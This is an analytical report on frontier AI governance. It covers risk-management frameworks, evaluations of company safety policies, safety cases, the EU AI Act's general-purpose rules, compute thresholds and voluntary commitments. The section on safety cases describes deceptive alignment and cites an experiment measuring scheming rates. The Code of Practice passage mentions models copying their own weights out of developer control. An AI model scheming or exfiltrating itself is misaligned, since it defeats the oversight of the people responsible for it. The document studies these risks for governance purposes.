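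Critics at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, also proposed a full alternative to the companies' policies. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the developer first sets a risk tolerance, then translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous the model has become, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or development stops. The risk tolerance and the level of capability together determine the minimum level of safeguards, just as *T*, *N*, *c* and *h* determine the smallest acceptable *s* in the example above.

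Campos and colleagues give a fictional example for hacking. If a model solves 60 percent of the problems in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the developer must protect its weights to the third of RAND's security levels. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. To find the right test score, the developer might run a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. The developer could ask them which tasks a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.

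Campos and colleagues credit Karnofsky for the if-then logic and call capabilities the most important risk indicator for developers. So the framework keeps the main idea of the policies Campos had criticized and adds the acceptable level of risk that he had said was missing. It also has outsiders and staff search for unforeseen dangers, using tests that do not start from a list of known risks. One example it gives of what these tests could find is models that can read very long documents. Such a model might help with a weapon by using material a user gives it, even if its training data contained nothing on the subject.

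However, the supporters had been right that risk is hard to measure. In a footnote to the Cybench example, Campos and colleagues concede that such links between test scores and real harm "remain challenging" and will need better methods. Another example in the framework allows up to a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how far AI is from the limits that aviation regulators set. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the real figure through a democratic process.

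### What twelve companies promised

By 2025, twelve companies had published the frontier safety policies they had promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Six others that had made the same promise had not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026), researchers at SaferAI compared the twelve companies' policies with the standard Campos and colleagues had proposed.

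The framework had 65 weighted criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each heading counted for a quarter of the total. Two researchers first scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

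In the revised version, overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. Nine companies scored 0 percent on identifying previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. These low scores are the clearest support for what Campos had said two years earlier, and the novelty of AI hardly excuses them. In an early version of its policy, OpenAI had a team looking for new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. It later dropped that commitment.

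Every company also scored below 25 percent on setting a risk tolerance. Some defined how much harm was too much. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm, and xAI set its limit for some kinds of misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept, which a risk tolerance must also specify.

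The scores measure how closely a document matches SaferAI's ideas about risk management, and they are weak evidence of how safe a company is. SaferAI proposed the framework, turned it into criteria and scored the policies. It also helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose their work for G42, describe their benchmark as aspirational, and publish the reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them. Judging whether a policy contains any process for finding unknown risks leaves relatively little room for bias.

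Several policies measure danger by comparison with competitors, much as the white knight clause did. Meta's thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they might not apply if a rival's model could do the same. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer has released an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Under rules like these, if one company relaxes its standards, the others have a reason to relax theirs.

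Two companies revised their policies while SaferAI was assessing them. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind originally illustrated one threshold with a doubling of the pace of AI research, then replaced that example with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company published an explanation that would let outsiders tell whether it made the change because it had learned something or because it wanted more freedom.

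### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, as Stelling and colleagues note. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

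Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on competitors. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) presented this version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the power to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the same main sections.

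The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Dafoe's programme at Oxford, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI may be right that the old promise was unrealistic, but this would not answer Mowshowitz, because the people who relied on the promise had no way of knowing it was unrealistic.

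In terms of the ISO cycle, Anthropic strengthened reporting and review but loosened its rule on risk treatment, which was one of the main things an RSP had added to standard risk management. ISO 31000 lists stopping an activity as one of several options for managers to weigh when the time comes. The early RSPs included a commitment to stop, made before anyone knew how much money the company would lose by stopping. A published risk tolerance would have let outsiders see how much more risk Anthropic had decided to accept. It would not have prevented the change, since a company that can withdraw a promise to pause can also raise its tolerance.

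### A method borrowed from nuclear power

AI researchers also borrowed the *safety case* outright from older industries. In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases in nuclear regulation in 1965. They spread to other industries after accidents led people to question the older approach, which required companies to follow detailed design rules but not to think through everything that might go wrong. A company making a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reader, who assumes the system is unsafe until shown otherwise.

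Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed using the method for frontier models. They worked at GovAI, so the proposal came from a direct successor of the group that had done much of the early first-principles research. Their safety case has four parts:

- The *scope* describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use a model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than a set margin.
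- The *objective* is the level of safety to show. The sketch requires less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The *argument* breaks this down into smaller claims. The sketch argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of several dangerous abilities.
- The *evidence* supports each claim, and includes test results, reports by outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much users could improve it.

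An internal or external reviewer then looks for weaknesses before the developer's board or a regulator makes a decision.

The method addresses Campos's main objection to the policies. A company can follow its safety policy perfectly and still cause a disaster if the thresholds are too high. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must also justify the policy itself by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. In the weapons example, the developer would have to defend "most graduates" as the threshold or pick a different one.

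An objective of 1 in 10 million per year is much easier to state than to meet. Testing alone could not establish that the risk is so low, since even thirty thousand successful tests support only a claim of about 1 in 10,000. The safety case therefore depends on the argument that the model lacks the necessary abilities, which tests can miss. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough even for near-term systems, and they add that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities.

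The older industries also had mixed results with safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the task as paperwork. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and say there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, though most practitioners think they are effective.

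### What the borrowers left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety assurance, found in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases differ a great deal from the safety cases AI researchers modelled them on. Their main criticism is that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as an argument to make at the end, when a developer has a finished model and wants to release it. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until they take the system out of service.

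How early a developer starts its safety case affects what the case can prove. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made good decisions about it for years, and test flights are only one check on those decisions. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases often call a model safe because testers could not get it to do anything terrible. A developer that starts earlier can decide what to leave out of the training data, or reject a design whose reasoning is harder for people to follow, but neither choice is available once the model is finished.

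Feakins and colleagues found other problems too. One published AI safety case claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and puts the evidence directly underneath, with no argument connecting them. Other researchers proposed reviewing "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases, apparently without knowing that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases. Some suggested that a developer's organisation and culture matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse may be true, since a company with a powerful and poorly understood model needs careful staff more.

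The criticism applies more to some of this work than to the rest. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote one of the first papers on the subject and deliberately limited it to deployment decisions. Buhl and colleagues also used deployment as their main example, but they mentioned that some industries write a safety case before development and keep it up to date, and that a safety case could inform a decision to begin training.

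Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers recommend safety cases because older industries have used them successfully, but that this success is little evidence that safety cases will work for AI if the researchers leave out most of what those industries do. The same applies to anyone who cites an older industry as a precedent.

Their alternative divides the argument into development, deployment and what happens afterwards. They apply it to two dangers: models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its developers want while secretly pursuing other goals. For weapons, the developer would first consider the training data. Since it cannot remove every dangerous fact from so much text, it would train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add safeguards because that training is imperfect.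 It would record the remaining risk, and a named person would decide whether to accept it.

The reasoning is orderly, but the last step is difficult. British safety law generally requires companies to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the harm in that comparison would appear infinite. They recommend the British rule as a solution, but a developer can't use it to decide where to stop if the harm has no upper limit. They also cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, in which extra training cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. By their account, a developer might accept the remaining risk. That would be a strange decision under a target of 1 in 10 million,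 although the two figures measure different things, since most scheming in an experiment would not kill anyone.

The safety specialists had plenty of advice on when to make an argument and how to organise it, but they had no ready-made way to show that a highly capable model is safe. They say that many of their quantitative methods may not work well for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

### What developers needed to invent

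The SaferAI evaluation gives some idea of which parts of risk management needed new methods. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
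| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the widest gap, and it is the area where AI companies could learn the most from other industries. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees that can challenge the chief executive. Some AI companies had copied parts of this, but seven of the twelve scored 0 percent for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior officer with clear responsibility for risk. Analysis has the lowest combined score, which suggests that no company had worked out how to measure the risks well. In one interpretation offered by Stelling and colleagues, the companies had failed to adopt existing governance methods, while good methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet.

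The policies did add things that ISO 31000 lacked. They named particular abilities to look for, tied security to those abilities, and called for testing models during training, before any customer could use them. Anthropic set the intervals between tests in both months and the computing power used for training, which no general standard could have specified. The promise to stop was also an addition, though it did not last. Campos himself thought that the tests, the descriptions of threats and many of the detailed safeguards belonged in a proper risk-management system.

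The policies had to recover more basic parts of risk management: a stated limit on risk, a search for dangers nobody had listed, and checks by people who did not answer to the managers making the decision. Developers could have learned from existing work that these were necessary. ISO had already published a version of its guidelines adapted to AI, and in 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, two of Buhl's later co-authors, reviewed which risk-assessment techniques from other industries would suit AI companies. A developer could have started with the ordinary risk-management cycle and added capability thresholds to it, as Campos and colleagues did in 2025.

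## Did the law need a new category for general-purpose AI?

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that took the same approach to software that European law already took to toys, machinery and medical devices. The proposal is therefore a fairly good test of what established regulatory thinking could produce for AI without first-principles research.

### A law built on intended purpose

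In European law, the *intended purpose* of a product is the use for which its maker supplies it. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. A company that sells the fabric for roads has to meet a different standard from one that sells it for dams. Purpose also matters in sales law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions it had been sold for.

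The European Commission applied the same idea to AI. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* promised to impose burdens only where a system was likely to pose a high risk to safety or fundamental rights. A system was high-risk if its provider, the company responsible for putting it on the market, intended it as a safety component of certain products or for a use in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment and policing. Assessors would check AI in toys or medical devices against the new requirements during the assessments they already carried out.

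The intended purpose also determined what a provider of a high-risk system had to do. Under the draft, tests "do not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". How accurate the system had to be and how long a company had to keep logs also depended on the purpose. This works well for a company that sells software for ranking job applications, because the company knows to test whether the rankings are fair.

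OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020 for any text task that customers could get it to do. Because OpenAI did not intend it for hiring or policing, the draft did not class the model as high-risk and required very little of OpenAI. A customer who built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for training data it had never seen. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The draft would have classed a program sold for that purpose as high-risk, but not a language model that could do the same job.

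The Commission could have known about this problem, because GPT-3 came out ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick blame path dependence. The Commission had settled its approach in a February 2020 white paper, when public debate was mostly about biased statistical software, and kept to it. It still described the basic choices in its proposal as "comprehensive and future-proof".

The gap extended beyond frontier AI. Mozilla (2022) pointed out that many ordinary cloud services, such as object detection sold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also came without a specified purpose. That makes part of the problem look less novel, since regulators have often had to decide who is responsible when one company makes a component and another builds it into a product.

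### From an exemption to a separate chapter

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the European Union, were the first to write general-purpose AI into the draft. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had noticed the gap in the law and proposed to make it an explicit exemption. It circulated a revised text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), on 29 November 2021. The new Article 52a stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the law's requirements.

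After taking over the presidency, France reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) quotes the new wording, which covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties. The Council's final position, in December 2022, kept this approach and defined the "intended purpose" of these systems as their possible use as high-risk systems. It also left the Commission to adapt the detailed obligations later, as Agence Europe reported. Up to this point, the governments were changing the wording of the old category to make it fit.

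OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted that position. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on *foundation models*, models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Negotiators then had to reconcile the two texts. According to a Council note, the governments wanted an article on general-purpose systems and the Parliament wanted one on foundation models, though both aimed to share responsibility more fairly among the companies involved.

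The talks nearly failed on this point. In the last days of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish presidency's compromise, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the French and German position to the start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The agreement reached on 9 December added what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls a "parallel governance track" alongside the product-safety categories.

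The law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and instructions for use, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) notes that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless the model poses a *systemic risk*. Providers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

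### Who asked for the change

Boine and Rolnick write that after ChatGPT's release, European policymakers realised the Act had a significant gap. The documents show that people had been arguing about the gap for more than a year by then.

Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues raised this question on 10 August 2021 in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. Most of the six authors worked at two research centres in Cambridge, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One of the six was Matthijs Maas, who later applied the idea of sociotechnical change to AI. The group named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, and warned that it was unclear whether the original developer or the company adapting a model would have to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to decide how to regulate the riskiest uses before such systems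 dominated the market.

These researchers belonged to the community around first-principles research, or were close to it, and they were right early. But they relied on existing research as well as first principles, citing legal scholars on the difficulty of updating regulation as technologies change and a study of how slowly arms-control regimes revise their lists. They supported the Commission's risk-based approach and mostly suggested ways to make it more adaptable.

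The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, pressed the point hardest. It first discussed general-purpose systems in March, in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). Two months later, its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered draft articles requiring providers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and submit to an outside assessment before release. In October it published an open letter, described in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on providers. The institute's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), lists regulating general-purpose models as its aim for the Act.

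People from a very different tradition also opposed exempting general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute published a brief against the exemption, led by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and others, with more than 50 signatories. Most of its lead authors were known for work on the harms AI already causes, and Gebru is a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk. They did not need a theory of superintelligence to see that exempting the largest developers would leave a gap in the law.

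The opposition came mainly from the companies. Time magazine reported that Google had told commissioners that classing general-purpose systems as high-risk could harm consumers and hamper innovation. In 2022, Microsoft co-signed an industry letter arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, because providers could not "exhaustively guess" what others would build. OpenAI also lobbied against the high-risk label, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, which relays Time's reporting. OpenAI replied that it had given policymakers an overview of its approach at their request.

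Researchers worried about existential risk were among the first to ask for the change, and a charity with the same worries campaigned for it throughout, but the documents do not show that they caused it. The first text to appear after the Cambridge submission did the opposite of what the submission recommended, and ChatGPT probably persuaded more members of the Parliament than any policy paper could. The campaigners also wanted third-party conformity assessment, which still had a section in the Future of Life Institute's (2023) recommendations for the final negotiations, but the final law does not require it for general-purpose models.

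### Would a repair have been enough?

Catelijne Muller, a lawyer at the Dutch organisation ALLAI, thought that general-purpose AI needed no separate status. In *General Purpose AI*, Muller (2023) proposed adding the notion of "reasonably foreseeable use", which is common in European product-safety law. A system would count as high-risk if its provider could reasonably foresee that somebody would use it for hiring. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation most worried about unprecedented technology, had relied on the same notion a year earlier and had credited ALLAI with part of its argument.

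Muller looked for requirements for high-risk systems that a provider could not meet without knowing how the system would be used. She found only a few, such as a rule that two people must check certain biometric identifications. By contrast, only the original developer could meet some other requirements. For example, a company that builds a medical tool on someone else's model cannot make the model's workings traceable if the developer has not designed it to keep logs.

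Muller's proposal would have dealt with most of the harms the Commission had in mind in 2021. Its drawback, which she acknowledged, was that almost every general-purpose system would have to meet the high-risk rules, because almost any of them could foreseeably be used in hiring or policing. The rules would apply even when people used a system to summarise meetings. Muller thought this would raise standards generally, but it would also have removed the distinction between risky and harmless uses, which was the point of a risk-based law. She did not consider whether anybody could meet the requirements, for example by showing that one model is accurate enough for several hundred purposes.

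The more serious difficulty is that the list of high-risk uses consists of jobs that a business or public authority might openly give to an AI system. It does not include helping a stranger make a nerve agent, or a system copying itself to another computer. A model's foreseeable uses can place it in a high-risk category only if that category is already on the list. Muller herself thought that recent developments might call for additional rules on manipulation, machine autonomy and unexpected behaviour.

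European law already had a precedent for such a tier. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their users do there. Legislators could have borrowed that structure for AI without any first-principles research. They would still have needed to know which models to put in the upper tier, and the number of users is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

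### Counting operations

The AI Act uses a *compute threshold*. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on criteria that include how many businesses use it.

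The compute threshold has closer links to first-principles research than any other instrument in the law. In 2021 Clarke and colleagues suggested that the EU's public database might one day record the computing resources used for each system. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple trigger for regulating frontier AI. Less than four months later, President Joe Biden adopted the same figure in an executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

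A *dense* model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on every token, or fragment of text, that it processes. For such a model the training compute is approximately

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token involves multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

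Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware used. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed they would have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, the total is 4.4 × 10^25. This differs from the original figure by about 15 percent, which does not matter when the threshold is so much lower than both.

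Compute is useful as a regulatory trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and tests of a finished model can miss dangerous ones. Chemicals law uses a proxy for similar reasons. Under the EU's REACH regulation of 2006, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne of it a year, and must carry out a fuller safety assessment from ten tonnes. Tonnage is a poor guide to how toxic a substance is, but it is easy to measure and helps the authorities decide where to look. The idea of such a trigger was therefore old, but AI researchers contributed the choice of compute, which came from studying what makes models more capable.

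### How the thresholds have held up

President Donald Trump ended the American threshold when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Department of Commerce had not yet finished the detailed reporting rule it had proposed the previous September. Trump objected to the order as a whole, so the revocation is not evidence for or against measuring compute.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Better data, further training and access to tools can all make a small model outperform a large one. In one of her examples, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, did better on standard tests than Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter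 model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula above, the Llama model used less than a fifth of Falcon's training compute.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and advise against using it to decide which safeguards a model needs. They defend it as a first filter for models that regulators should examine more closely. Such a filter may raise some false alarms if the closer examination is not too expensive, but it should miss few dangerous models.

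Training compute can work as a filter even when it ranks models in the wrong order, as GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from additional training in reasoning than from a larger initial run. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have put the less capable one first, but a filter set at 10^25 would probably have caught both.

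The Chinese company DeepSeek is a harder case for the defenders. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, so the formula should use the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version with extra training in reasoning, which matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. The filter had missed a model close to the frontier. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only after someone had noticed it.

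The threshold also catches more models every year. When negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30, many of which were no longer among the most capable. The threshold can therefore be too high to catch an efficient new model and still too low to single out the frontier. The Commission can change it, but that does not help with a model like R1. The count also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training, which gives reasoning models much of their ability.

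Hooker was right that a single number would become outdated quickly. But regulators would not necessarily have done better without one in 2023, because they had no other measure that a company could report before training. Heim and Koessler's more modest claim has held up better, provided that regulators also have a way to find the models the filter misses.

### Companies instead of models

Another approach is to regulate large developers instead of classifying their models. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested deciding which companies to regulate by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on frontier research will probably be near the frontier whichever training method it uses. Regulators could also examine how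 the company handles unreleased models, which rules for products on the market may not cover.

Financial regulators have long used this approach, and it has sometimes failed. After the crisis of 2007–8, the US Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in March 2023. Although it had been too small for the strictest rules, the government used an exception for systemic risk to protect the bank's depositors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach to banks of this size had hindered effective supervision.

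American states have combined the two triggers. California's law on frontier AI, passed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York later adopted similar tests. The revenue test spares small companies and universities, but revenue has little to do with danger. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Such a company could train a very powerful model and still avoid the heavier duties.

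A compute threshold fails when a developer finds a more efficient method, and a size threshold fails when a small or secretive company gets ahead. A regulator who can act when either threshold is met will therefore miss fewer models than one who relies on a single threshold. The state laws impose their heavier duties only when both are met, which makes those duties easier to escape.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

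The AI Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Commission asked independent experts to draft it. In March 2025, during the drafting, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken parts of the rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

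The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025 with a chapter on safety and security. First-principles researchers and specialists in risk management had helped draft it. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on governance, and Marta Ziosi, who later led the study of open problems in AI risk management, was a vice-chair of the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

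Most of the chapter follows the risk-management cycle, with additions for AI at nearly every stage.

| Duty | From ordinary risk management | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safety framework | A written process that the company follows and reviews | Points during development at which the company assesses the model again |
| Identify risks | A structured search that goes beyond a fixed list | Four risks to assess in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
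| Analyse risks | Scenarios, and estimates of probability and severity | Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities |
| Decide what is acceptable | Criteria set in advance, with a safety margin | Risk tiers defined by what the model can do |
| Reduce risks | Safeguards, and a decision not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Training a model to refuse requests, and protecting its weights from theft |
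| Assign responsibility | Oversight, adequate staff and money, internal checks and a healthy risk culture | Very little |
| Report serious incidents | Deadlines that depend on the harm | Reports if a model copies its own weights out of the company's control |

The middle column includes several things that most companies had left out of their own frontier safety policies, above all the search for unlisted risks and the internal checks. The Code is less strict about the acceptable level of risk. Developers must define their tiers by capabilities, but estimates of probability are optional. Siméon Campos complained in 2023 that nobody could tell how much risk a company had accepted, and his complaint therefore still applies to a company that fully complies with the Code.

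The right-hand column lists fewer institutions and more techniques. A specialist from banking or aviation could have drafted the rules on responsibility with almost no help, but probably would not have thought of the Code's five-day deadline for reporting that a model has copied itself out of its developer's systems.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

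The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models put on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

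*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes these rules as a shift from reactive to proactive governance and questions whether authorities can enforce them. Two months of full powers is too short a time to tell whether they can. An investigation of a large technology company under European competition or privacy law usually takes years, and the Commission has no earlier case that shows what counts as an adequate assessment of a model's risks.

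## Did voluntary commitments fail in the ways older research predicted?

In 2023, while the EU was writing the AI Act, the Biden administration asked AI companies to make voluntary commitments. The Trump administration did the same in 2026. Scholars had already spent decades studying *self-regulation*, in which an industry or company sets and enforces its own rules, and their findings were publicly available.

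### Why firms break promises that would help them all

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why groups often fail to do things that would benefit all their members. Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size. A safety measure would cost one of them $10 million and protect the industry's reputation, a benefit worth $60 million to the ten firms together. The firm would get only a tenth of that benefit, $6 million, so it does better to skip the measure and rely on the others. A penalty of more than $4 million for skipping the measure would make it worth adopting. A firm with half the industry's sales might adopt it alone, because it would gain $30 million.

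Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two dangers besides free riding. One is adverse selection, when poor performers join a scheme to hide among good ones. The other is moral hazard, when members sign up and then skip the work because nobody can see whether they did it.

Some sociologists were more hopeful. They expected that even without formal penalties, firms would embarrass laggards at meetings, pick up new norms and copy what worked elsewhere. The chemical industry was a good test of this.

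### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

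The programme had more than 100 management practices but required no specific level of performance. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could comply by using less paper in their offices. They assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no company for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) had identified collective-action problems in the programme before two business scholars measured its effects.

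In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the programme with the rest of the chemical industry. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of toxic emissions that American factories have had to report since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in any one year.

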